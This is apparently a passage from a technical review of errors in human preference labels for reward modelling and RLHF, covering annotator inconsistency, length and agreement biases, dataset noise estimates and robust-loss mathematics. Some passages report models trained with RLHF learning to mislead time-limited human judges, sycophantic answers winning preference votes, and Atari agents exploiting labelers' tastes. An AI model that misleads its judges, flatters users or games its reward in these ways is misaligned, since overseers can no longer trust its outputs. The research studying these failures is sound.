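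The researchers saw no basis for a stable preference in the 25 PRISM cases already described, but they classified 19 other cases in which someone had scored the same answer differently. They judged that 14 of these involved competing standards. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. Four cases looked like careless reading, such as scores of 47 and 1 for an answer that merely repeated the question. The last seemed to be a real but unsettled opinion. All 18 cases involving greetings or similar small talk fell into the "no preference" group, partly because the researchers assigned cases to groups by how plausible a preference was.

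A different measure links inconsistency to milder judgements. For each person, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within a theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that person's scores

A ratio near 1 means that an annotator's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Higher ratios correlated with lower harm scores (−0.65). Annotators with below-median ratios scored prompts about 13 points higher on average than those above the median. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the data toward leniency.

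This measure doesn't use repeated items, so careful distinctions can look like inconsistency. Someone who scores five privacy prompts at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because the prompts differ will get a higher ratio than someone who scores them all at 95. Scores near the top of the scale also have little room to vary, so a theme that nearly everyone finds very harmful will tend to have high scores and low ratios. This could produce a negative correlation without any lenient bias. In the paper's statistical model, the ratio varied more between themes than between people, which makes this explanation plausible.

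Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the more inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They simulated this by repeatedly drawing five annotators and calling a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. They don't show how these counts produce 18.6%. The choice of annotators clearly affects the verdicts of panels this small, but the result doesn't establish that the filtered verdicts are more accurate. Screening annotators in advance would also be difficult, because age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio.

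These results all concern scores, which can be less stable than choices between two answers, so the rates from PRISM and PluriHarms don't apply directly to preference labels. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where people made aesthetic judgements, one annotator gave the highest or lowest score 10% of the time and another 81%. Individual rankings correlated more closely with the group's when people compared pairs (0.78 to 0.92) than when they gave scores (0.71 to 0.87). Pairwise choices can also be unstable. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of theirs after three days.

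### Confident, long and agreeable answers

If judges make mistakes because of a feature of the text, a reward model can learn to reward that feature. The clearest evidence comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), which used hidden instructions to make language models write assertively or cautiously, and in complex or simple language. One group of crowdworkers scored the texts for quality, another marked errors and a third rated their assertiveness and complexity. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

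The crowdworkers missed factual errors and misstatements of the source material that the researchers caught, and they missed more of them in assertive texts. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written without special instructions, but the crowdworkers reported more. Random flips would narrow the difference between these two kinds of text but would not reverse it, provided they affected both at the same rate and that rate was below one half.

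Assertive texts also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that good answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores. The comparison of error marks is stronger evidence because it uses a separate reference, although that reference is the researchers' own judgements.

Inattention doesn't seem to explain the result. In a related experiment with similar quality checks, the researchers sometimes included an answer written for a different prompt, and crowdworkers scored it lower more than 97% of the time. They also marked these answers as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts independently of the prompt. Their bad overall impression of an answer had apparently affected how they judged its facts. An annotator can therefore pass an attention check and still make structured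 errors.

People tend to choose longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites this tendency in several methods of collecting preferences, while *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the link between length and preference as weak. When Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length, preference for their model's summaries over human-written ones fell by about five percentage points, but people still chose the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time.

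Annotators who prefer longer answers may be right, because a longer summary can contain more of what a reader needs. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, two methods that made reward models less sensitive to length also made them worse at predicting preferences, and more than doubled their failures on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. To show that length misleads people, a study would need pairs of answers in which the extra words add nothing useful.

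The same problem affects research on flattery. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that Sharma and colleagues (2023) found matching the user's beliefs to be among the features that best predicted which answer people preferred. But agreeing with the user is good when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI model to assess both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it, in three datasets of human preferences. HH-RLHF contains crowdworkers' choices between replies from an assistant, Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of a public website, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries.

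| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

With ties excluded, people preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% of the time in the third. Part of this preference is justified. In the first two datasets, the more agreeable answer won by 14 or 15 percentage points when users made valid factual claims.

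When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable answer won by 23 points in Chatbot Arena. If ties were as common in these conversations as in the whole dataset, voters who had a more and a less agreeable option chose the more agreeable one about 74% of the time. The more agreeable answer won by only 3 points in HH-RLHF and lost by 2 in Community Alignment. An overall average can therefore hide a subset in which most labels may favour the worse answer. However, Chatbot Arena usually compares different models, so the more agreeable answer may have been better in other ways.

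The margin in favor of agreeable answers didn't change consistently with the stakes for the user who made the claim. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, it rose from 8 to 16 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 13 to 3 in HH-RLHF. This comparison doesn't cover the stakes for the person choosing an answer.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people favoured sycophantic answers about half the time, compared with 75% to 85% for language models acting as judges. Developers who replace human labels with AI labels may therefore get more consistent labels with a stronger bias towards sycophancy.

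### Persuasive answers and limited time

Confident answers do the most harm when judges don't have enough time to check them. Hosking and colleagues cite a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Both groups of researchers attribute this preference to the answers' style.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), people had between three and ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. Training the model with RLHF made its answers more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18 on programming problems.

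An error rate measured before training may therefore underestimate errors afterwards, even with the same judges and time limit, because the chance of an error can depend on how the model has learned to write. Simulations with a fixed flip rate leave this out. More time would help judges with answers they know how to check, but probably less when they lack the knowledge. The Nairobi students, for example, worked longer for a large bonus but improved little.

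### Why noise estimates for public datasets differ

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated how much of five public datasets is noise.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Labels flagged as possible errors |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | 6.1% |
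| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) | People | 47.8% |

The error estimates come from Cleanlab, a program that compares each label with a model's prediction and flags labels that the prediction strongly contradicts. The share of flagged labels measures how hard the labels are to predict, not how often people were wrong. A model that guessed at random would contradict about half of a balanced set of labels, so the figure for SHP could reflect a model that predicts little better than chance.

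The format of the data probably explains much of the difference. Pan and colleagues study reward models that judge one answer at a time. HelpSteer suits these models because it scores each answer's helpfulness, but HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two answers was preferred. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 labels in HH-RLHF, about twice the 161,000 training comparisons that Gao and colleagues list. This suggests that Pan and colleagues split each comparison into one "good" and one "bad" answer.

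Splitting each comparison into one answer labeled "good" and one labeled "bad" can create apparent errors even when the judges made no mistakes. Suppose two answers to one prompt have true scores of 9 and 7, and two answers to another have 4 and 2. The judges correctly choose the 9 and the 4, so the 7 is labeled "bad" and the 4 "good". A model that scores answers accurately would contradict at least one of those two labels, wherever it drew the line between good and bad.

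A low rate doesn't prove that the labels are clean either. If annotators consistently favour assertive answers, a model can learn to predict their choices, and the program is unlikely to flag them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their training method could fail when errors resemble systematic patterns in clean data. Yet they treat the labels in the three datasets with low rates as a reliable reference, then flip some of them to simulate noise.

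Other estimates measure error against different references. The figures of 20–40% that Gao and colleagues collected include 26% for SHP, little more than half the figure above. That 26% is how often a reward model disagreed with the human labels, which doesn't by itself show whether the model or the labels were wrong. Gao and colleagues counted it as the reward model's error rate, while Pan and colleagues, who also compared human labels with a model's predictions, counted disagreements as possible errors in the labels.

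Only one row in Gao and colleagues' table covers human judges. It lists a noise rate of 19–37% for crowdworkers choosing between chatbot answers on the MT-Bench benchmark. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers disagreed with the researchers on 27% of the training pairs, which is within that range. But if the researchers also make mistakes, only about 16% of the labels would be wrong by the earlier calculation. A benchmark could not simply use any of these figures as its flip rate.

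### What a dataset needs to record

Most preference datasets can't show what kind of errors they contain, because the same person rarely judges the same pair twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to find people who answer almost at random but not to measure anyone precisely. If someone's true rate of agreement with their own earlier answers is 70%, an estimate from 20 repeats has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. A developer can find out whether errors depend on the pair by pooling repeats from many people and comparing close pairs with clear ones.

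Some repeated comparisons should keep the two answers in their original order, and others should swap them. A judge who picks a different answer after a swap has chosen the same side twice. If this happens on 100 pairs, random slips would produce about 50 cases of left twice and 50 of right twice, whereas 80 cases of left twice would suggest a bias toward the left. Repeats in the original order show how often the judge changes her mind without a swap.

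*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a study in which people rated the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale. Annotators saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the order reversed, and also rated some pairs of identical answers as attention checks. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, but two different annotators came that close on only 78% of their ratings of overall similarity. Annotators were more consistent with themselves than with each other, though similarity ratings may be easier to repeat than preferences.

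Comparing how often judges agree with themselves and with each other requires several judges per pair and a code identifying who gave each label. If judges repeat their own choices 90% of the time, two judges with the same preferences who make independent mistakes should also agree 90% of the time. If they agree only 70% of the time, their preferences probably differ. A dataset that stores only the majority label lacks the individual labels needed for this comparison. The time of each label and its place in the session also matter, because a judge's errors may change with her condition. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for this effect.

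Finding errors that all annotators make every time also requires checking some pairs against an outside source, such as a code test or an expert with enough time to check the facts. Pairs that differ only in tone or length can then show which features of the text mislead annotators.

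## Experiments that train on human labels and simulated labels side by side

Annotation records can show that people's errors follow patterns, but not how much those patterns affect training. To measure the effect, researchers can train the same system on the same task twice, once with human labels and once with simulated ones. The results could differ because of how many labels are wrong or which ones are wrong, so the ideal experiment adds a run with random errors at the human error rate. If 8% of the human labels contradict the reference answer, the researchers start with correct labels for the same pairs and flip 8% at random. Any difference between that run and the human one then comes from which labels are wrong.

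### Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) came close to this design. The program first imitated an expert's recorded play, then learned from labels on pairs of 1.7-second clips. In most runs, a simulated judge preferred the clip that earned more points. In others, contractors with no reinforcement learning experience labeled the pairs. Both the simulated judge and the contractors could supply up to 6,800 labels.

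| Game | Score with simulated labels | Result with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | Better |
| Breakout | 85 | Clearly worse |
| Enduro | 1,200 | Similar |
| Hero | 35,000 | Similar |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | Clearly worse |
| Pong | 19 | Clearly worse |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | Similar |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | Similar |
| Seaquest | 500 | Similar |

The scores come from runs that also used automatic labels favouring the expert's play over the program's early attempts. The last column compares human and simulated labels without those automatic labels.

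The contractors mislabeled between 5% and 10% of pairs. When Ibarz and colleagues added random mistakes to the simulated labels at similar rates, the mistakes did little harm in most games but significantly lowered scores in Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes can therefore explain part of the shortfall in that game, but probably very little of it in Breakout and Pong. The reward model allowed for 10% random answers, which may have limited the harm.

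The contractors also rewarded different behaviour than the game score did. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the program sometimes gained by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the score ignores, and the program became passive. They also favoured clips in which the program seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, which trapped it in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

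The strength of this evidence about structured error depends on what the 5–10% includes. If it includes every label that contradicted the game score, the contractors' errors did more harm in Breakout and Pong than the same number of random errors. If it includes only slips, the contractors contradicted the score more than 5–10% of the time, and that higher rate could explain some of the harm.

Patterned errors were sometimes harmless. In Q*bert, the contractors missed small differences, such as whether the program had covered one tile or two. Over longer stretches of play, the reward model trained on their labels still matched the true score about as well as the one trained on simulated labels.

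Other differences between the runs make the comparison less certain. Ibarz and colleagues ran each simulated condition three times but had only one human run for each game. Breakout scores also vary widely depending on whether the program learns to send the ball behind the wall. The simulated judge labeled new clips after every round of training, while the contractors did so about every 12 rounds.

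### Scripted and human teachers for robots

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared three reward models on simulated robots. The simplest scores each moment separately, the second also uses earlier moments, and the paper's own model also learns how much weight to give each moment. The researchers labeled the clips themselves, then repeated the training with labels from a scripted teacher that, like B-Pref's Oracle, always prefers the clip with more task reward.

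| Tasks | Teacher | Simplest model | Model with memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Scripted | 26 | 39 | 50 |
| Maze | Human | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Walking and hopping | Scripted | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| Walking and hopping | Human | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot arm | Scripted | 77 | 73 | 78 |
| Robot arm | Human | 73 | 69 | 75 |

The arm scores are success rates, and on the other tasks a score of 100 matches expert performance. The two older models did worse with human labels than with scripted ones in every group, while Preference Transformer's scores changed little. On the walking and hopping tasks, which model did best also depended on whether the teacher was human or scripted. Kim and colleagues conclude that tests with scripted teachers can be misleading.

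The change in ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on the one walking and hopping dataset, out of four, whose scores varied enormously between runs. Without that dataset, Preference Transformer ranks first with both scripted labels (averaging 94) and human labels (averaging 89).

In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Lee and colleagues (2023) found a separate problem with the maze results, which is that the goal changes with each episode in the recorded data but stays the same in the test. When they corrected this mismatch, standard algorithms that had reached the goal in up to two-thirds of attempts mostly failed.

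On other robot tasks, An and colleagues compared their own method, which needs no reward model, with two systems that both used Preference Transformer's reward model but trained the robot with different algorithms. When scripted labels replaced human ones, one of these systems did much worse, while the other system and their own method changed little. The ranking stayed the same because the affected system was already the weakest with human labels, averaging 62 on the walking and hopping tasks, compared with 68 and 79 for the other two. Scripted labels thus made one system look worse here but made two reward models look better in Kim and colleagues' experiment, so no single correction would convert results from scripted labels into results from human labels.

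These experiments don't isolate human error. The scripted teacher made no mistakes, so the noise rates didn't match. The human labelers were also sometimes right when they disagreed with the scripted teacher. In one pair, the scripted teacher preferred a robot ant that was closer to the goal but had flipped over. The human labelers were experts working from written criteria, so they probably made fewer careless mistakes than paid annotators would. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* reuses these expert labels, mostly in sets of 100 pairs, so its results with human labels have the same limitation.

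### Judging where a clip leads

People may disagree with a scripted teacher because they consider what will happen after the clip ends. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. In a task without chance events,

regret = value of the start − (reward during the clip + value of the end)

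The value of a position is the total reward the best possible behaviour would earn from there. Suppose each step costs one point and two clips start five steps from the goal. In the first clip, the robot moves two steps closer, giving a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In the second, it moves two steps away, giving a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so a Bradley–Terry model based on summed reward gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. Using regret instead gives the first clip a 98% chance.

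Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 online workers, who had first learned to play a game about a delivery van. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people's choices still depended on where the clips started and ended. Regret predicted the choices slightly better than summed reward did, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62, where guessing would give 0.69. The regret model typically gave 57% probability to the option a person chose, and the summed-reward model gave 54%, so most of the unpredictability remained even with regret.

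The choice of model also affected what the van learned. With about 20 to 90 human labels, a learner that assumed regret reached near-optimal play more often than one that assumed summed reward. With several hundred labels, both always reached it. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the labels specifically to help the summed-reward learner, and without those labels it did worse than moving at random. The regret learner also did better in simulations on 100 other versions of the game, where each learner trained on simulated labels that followed its own assumption.

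A learner that assumes summed reward will therefore treat some sensible choices as noise, or learn distorted rewards to explain them. Correcting for a flip rate would not help, because the labels are not flipped. The contractors who penalised deaths in Montezuma's Revenge may have been judging future prospects in this way, although they were told to judge only what they could see in the clip.

This mismatch matters less for chatbots. Knox and colleagues point out that regret and summed reward predict the same preferences when two options start from the same point and run to the end of the task without chance events. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there.

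### AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) provide the best case for using random flips as a stand-in for human error. They built 13 simulated annotators by giving different prompts to three OpenAI models, then reversed 25% of the annotators' choices at random. Crowdworkers and simulated annotators labeled pairs of answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained language models on each set of labels. The table shows how often each model's answers beat those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. People judged the models trained on human labels, and simulated annotators without the added flips judged those trained on simulated labels.

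| Method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no preference labels | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 answers by reward model score | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Further training on the best of several answers | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Further training on the preferred answer in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The four methods rank in the same order in both columns. Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98, but it drops to 0.94 without systems they did not train, such as GPT-4. A method's effect can still differ when the rankings match. Training on the preferred answers made no difference in the simulation, but with human labels and judges it left the model six points worse than where it started.

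The simulator also reproduced overoptimization. With human labels, win rates rose and then fell as the models earned higher scores from the reward model. The same happened with the simulator's 13 annotators and added label flips, but not with a single, consistent GPT-4 annotator. A researcher using only GPT-4's labels would have concluded that choosing the best of 1,024 answers was much better than PPO, which is the opposite of the result with human labels.

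Most of this overoptimization came from the flips. When Dubois and colleagues removed them and kept the 13 annotators, win rates kept rising as the reward model chose from more answers. When they added flips to the single GPT-4 annotator, overoptimization seemed to appear, though it was strongest with both flips and varied annotators.

The 25% flip rate was chosen because it was the lowest rate tested that produced overoptimization; 17.5% did not. The match with human data on overoptimization is therefore partly a result of how the rate was chosen, and the rate seems too high to represent people's inconsistency. A single human label contradicted the majority of three others 35% of the time, compared with 26% for the simulated annotators without flips and 43% with them. A flip rate of about 11% would have matched the human figure if every pair were equally difficult, or about 15% if the simulated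 annotators' disagreement before flips were confined to about half the pairs.

Both estimates are below the 17.5% random noise that did not produce overoptimization, so human labels may have caused it partly through something other than random noise. This evidence is only suggestive, because the human and simulated experiments used different judges as well as different labels.

The experiment also can't detect harm from biases that labelers and judges share. People preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and the simulated annotators 64%. If human labels teach a model to write needlessly long answers, and people with the same taste judge those answers, the model's win rate goes up. A falling win rate reveals only the errors that new judges don't repeat, the kind that random flips imitate best.

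A simulator that ranks methods correctly may still be a poor source of training labels or settings. When people judged models trained with PPO, the one trained on AlpacaFarm's noisy labels won 43% of comparisons, no better than the starting model's 44%. The one trained on GPT-4's consistent labels won 50%, and the one trained on human labels won 55%. The best penalty for moving away from the starting model was 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones. A developer who copied the simulator's penalty would therefore have set it too low for human labels, though the best value depends partly on the scale of the reward model's scores.

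### More recent simulated judges

Researchers have since tried to make simulated judges more realistic, often by matching how often people err. In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) gave most of their simulated judges error rates between 15% and 40%, because an earlier study had found rates of 12% to 37% in people. Each judge follows B-Pref's error model with its own randomly drawn settings. But the method for combining their labels assumes that their errors are independent, and nothing in the simulation causes the same misleading feature to affect all of them. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) scales its rewards so that the average preference probability is 0.9. This sets the overall noise level but does not test whether the errors occur on the pairs that people get wrong.

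Some recent tests use human labels for only part of the process. *ResponseRank* (2025) improves the accuracy of reward models on both human and simulated data, but uses only simulated labels to test whether those models lead to better behaviour. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) uses a hand-written reward instead of a human judge to measure how well its method works.

Other simulators change what the judge values. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) defines its simulated preferences using the long-run value of each action, which is close to Knox and colleagues' regret. *From Weights to Words* (2026) puts 50 simulated participants through the same procedure as its human ones. Each simulated participant gives a few qualities heavy weight and the rest none, because the human participants' choices suggested that most of them did the same.

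## What the mathematics guarantees when errors are not random

Comparing models trained on human and simulated labels can show that the results differ, but it rarely shows which errors caused the difference. A calculation can hold the noise rate fixed and change only which pairs are mislabeled. It also shows what a robustness proof assumes about the errors.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury and colleagues worked out how to undo random flips when a developer knows their rate. Let L(w,l) be the ordinary DPO loss on a label that records w as the winner and l as the loser. It equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to w being preferred. Their method, robust DPO, replaces it with

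corrected loss = [(1 − e)L(w,l) − eL(l,w)] / (1 − 2e)

The second term subtracts part of the loss that the opposite label would have produced. Suppose the clean label favours A over B. The recorded label favours A with probability 1 − e and B with probability e, so the average corrected loss is

(1 − e) × [(1 − e)L(A,B) − eL(B,A)] / (1 − 2e) + e × [(1 − e)L(B,A) − eL(A,B)] / (1 − 2e)

The L(B,A) terms cancel, and the coefficient on L(A,B) is ((1 − e)² − e²)/(1 − 2e), which equals 1. The corrected loss is therefore unbiased, meaning its average equals the loss on the clean label, whatever the model currently predicts.

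For example, suppose the clean label favours A, the model gives A a probability of 0.8, and the flip rate is 20%. The loss on the clean label is 0.22. The corrected loss is −0.24 if the recorded label favours A and 2.07 if it favours B, so its average is 0.8 × (−0.24) + 0.2 × 2.07 = 0.22, the same as the clean loss.

A bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove for a simplified class of language models implies that robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as DPO would need with clean ones, where e is the flip rate. That is 2.8 times as many at a 20% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%.

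In one of their tests, a model learned to write positive film reviews from preference labels with 40% flipped at random. The reviews' average score on a sentiment classifier was 0.88 after plain DPO and 0.99 after robust DPO, the same as after DPO on clean labels. Applying the correction to a separate reward model instead raised the average from 0.78 to 0.94. They had removed pairs with close scores and flipped labels in the rest at a constant rate, so the errors matched the method's assumption exactly.

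The proof treats e as known, but in practice Chowdhury and colleagues choose it by cross-validation, trying several values and checking the results on held-out data. If the held-out labels share a bias with the training labels, this check will favour whichever value best reproduces the bias.

### Label smoothing is a different loss

An older remedy, label smoothing, looks almost the same:

smoothed loss = (1 − e)L(w,l) + eL(l,w)

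It adds the opposite label's loss instead of subtracting it, which has nearly the reverse effect. Take a pair on which 90% of clean labels favour A, and flip 20% of the labels at random. With unlimited data, the three losses lead to these probabilities for A:

| Loss | Learned probability |
|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.74 |
| Label smoothing | 0.64 |
| Corrected loss | 0.90 |

The flips have already pulled the probability towards one half, and label smoothing pulls it further. Label smoothing has an advantage when data are scarce. If a pair has a single label, label smoothing stops pushing the scores apart once the model reaches a probability of 1 − e, or 0.8 here. The corrected loss keeps pushing them apart indefinitely, because it adds e/(1 − 2e), or a third, to the weight of every label. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid runaway scores in their proofs by limiting the size of the model's parameters.

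Robust DPO and label smoothing are easy to confuse. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) call the label-smoothing loss "robust DPO", so the mathematical link they derive between robust DPO and their own method is actually a link to label smoothing.

Christiano and colleagues build the errors into the predicted probability. With unlimited data and the right e, this method also recovers 0.90, although it is not unbiased in the sense above.

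### When every error rate is below one half

The error rate may instead depend on the pair x, in which case we write it as e(x). As with random flips, the better option gets the majority of labels wherever e(x) is below one half.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove the general version for any task with two possible labels. If every error rate is below one half, the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on noisy labels also makes the fewest on clean ones. They also bound the damage when training falls short of the best classifier:

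excess error on clean labels ≤ excess error on noisy labels / (1 − 2 × highest error rate)

If the highest error rate is 45%, a classifier one percentage point worse than the best on noisy labels could be up to 10 points worse on clean ones. At 49%, it could be up to 50 points worse.

The guarantee covers only which response the majority prefers, not how large that majority is. Suppose a developer wants to keep the pairs on which at least 80% of clean labels would agree. With a 10% error rate, 80% agreement falls to 74% in the noisy labels, but with a 30% error rate it falls to 62%. No single cutoff works for both, so a developer who doesn't know the error rate e(x) can't reliably tell strong preferences from weak ones.

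There is also a condition that matters a great deal for reward models. The result assumes that the classifier can treat every pair separately, and Menon and colleagues warn that it may fail for a more restricted model. A reward model is restricted, because it gives each answer one score and uses that score in every comparison. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, and every clean label reflects this order. A is harder to judge than the others, perhaps because it is correct but badly written, so the error rate is 45% on both pairs that include it. With equal numbers of labels, the best Bradley–Terry fit is as follows:

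| Pair | Error rate | Labels favouring the better answer | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 45% | 55% | 39% |
| B over C | 5% | 95% | 79% |
| A over C | 45% | 55% | 71% |

Answer A is the better answer and wins a majority of the labels in every comparison, but the reward model scores B above A. B gets most of its wins by beating C by a wide margin, and the model can fit those wins only by raising B's score, so collecting more labels would not correct the ranking.

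The order that contradicts the fewest labels would still be A, B, C. Menon and colleagues cite a 2015 theorem by Ghosh and colleagues that guarantees this whenever the model could fit the clean labels perfectly. But DPO and reward models minimise a logarithmic loss instead of the number of contradictions. This loss is much easier to optimise but lacks the guarantee. Menon and colleagues also cite a 2008 result by Long and Servedio showing that, for simple linear models and a broad family of such losses, even uniform random flips can make a classifier no better than guessing.

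### Errors that peak near ties

The problem disappears if errors become rarer as the difference between the items in a pair grows. Menon and colleagues prove that such noise preserves the order of the clean probabilities, from the most evenly split pair to the most lopsided. The table compares this pattern with its reverse.

| Clean probability | Error rate if errors peak near ties | Observed | Error rate if errors peak on clear pairs | Observed |
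|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40% | 0.52 | 5% | 0.59 |
| 0.80 | 20% | 0.68 | 20% | 0.68 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 0.91 | 40% | 0.59 |

The observed probabilities rise with the clean ones in the third column, but in the last column the observed preference is no clearer for the clearest pair than for the closest pair.

If the error rate depends only on the value gap in this way, the labels remain Fechnerian. The better of two answers then beats any third answer at least as often as the worse one does, so a Bradley–Terry model trained on equal numbers of labels per pair ranks the answers correctly.

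Menon and colleagues tested this kind of noise on images of handwritten sixes and sevens, with errors concentrated on the images that were hardest to tell apart. When 30% of the training labels were wrong, ordinary linear regression still classified 94% of new images correctly. When 45% were wrong, its accuracy fell to 69%. A method that learned the function relating scores to label probabilities, which a Bradley–Terry model fixes in advance, reached 81%.

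Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model needs only to rank answers correctly, since any increasing transformation of the true scores picks the same best answer. This holds for choosing the best of several answers to a prompt, but in standard RLHF the size of the scores matters too, because the trained model's probability for each answer depends on exp(r/β). Noise that shrinks the differences between scores therefore makes RLHF change the trained model less than it should.

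Sun, Shen and Ton also state an assumption that leads to the Bradley–Terry formula. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each answer, and the difference between the two biases follows the same logistic distribution, centred on zero, for every pair. A shared preference for longer answers violates this assumption. If all annotators add a bonus of 1 to the longer answer, and the shorter one is better by 0.5, they choose the better answer 38% of the time. Most annotators choose the worse answer whenever the shorter one is better by less than the bonus.

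### What labels can't reveal

Suppose 42% of the labels on a pair favour A. This could happen because 90% of clean labels favour A and judges err 60% of the time, or because 10% favour A and judges err 40% of the time. In general, if p is the probability that a clean label favours A and e is the error rate, replacing p with 1 − p and e with 1 − e leaves the observed probability unchanged. A is the better answer in the first case and the worse one in the second, and collecting more labels cannot show which case is true.

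Several labels per pair can narrow the error rate to two values that add up to 100%, but cannot show which is correct. If each pair has one right answer and judges err independently, two judges agree 68% of the time whether the error rate is 20% or 80%. *InstanT* (2023), which studies classification with few labels, proves that three informative noisy labels per item are necessary and sufficient to identify that item's error rates when these can differ between classes. But such results leave open whether "yes" and "no" are swapped throughout, as *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) states explicitly for yes-or-no labels.

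Even the size of the error rate can't be determined from a single label per item without further assumptions. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, assume that similar items have similar error rates, reasoning that people tend to mislabel similar items in the same way. This assumption helps estimate the rates but doesn't remove the ambiguity, because if e(x) is similar on two pairs, so is 1 − e(x).

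The usual solution is to assume that e(x) is below one half everywhere, as Menon and colleagues do in their main results. About two-thirds of people's choices between disguised gambles were wrong, which violates that assumption.

A preference for long answers flips labels in one direction, which a single error rate e(x) per pair can hide. Suppose a judge picks the longer answer on half of the pairs regardless of quality and gives the clean label on the rest. If 90% of clean labels favour the shorter answer, only 45% of recorded labels do. Menon and colleagues' most general model handles this by giving each pair two error rates, one for each possible clean label. Here a clean label for the short answer flips half the time, while one for the long answer never does. The labels still contain information as long as the two rates add up to less than 1, but the majority label no longer reliably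 shows which answer is better. A developer who knew this judge's habit should conclude that the short answer is better whenever it gets more than 25% of the labels.

Liang and colleagues argue that preference learning doesn't need two error rates, because swapping the positions of the two answers also swaps the labels. This is a good argument for errors that depend on an answer's position, but it doesn't apply to errors that depend on length, since swapping the answers doesn't change how long they are.

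### Three datasets with 20% of labels wrong

Three datasets can have the same noise rate but need different remedies. In each, every pair has a right answer, and all clean labels match it.

- In the uniform dataset, 20% of labels are wrong on every pair.
- In the length-biased dataset, 5% of labels are wrong on four-fifths of the pairs. On the other fifth, the worse answer is longer and 80% are wrong.
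- In the near-tie dataset, judges toss a coin on 40% of the pairs, where the value gap is 0.1. On the rest, where the gap is 1, they make no errors.

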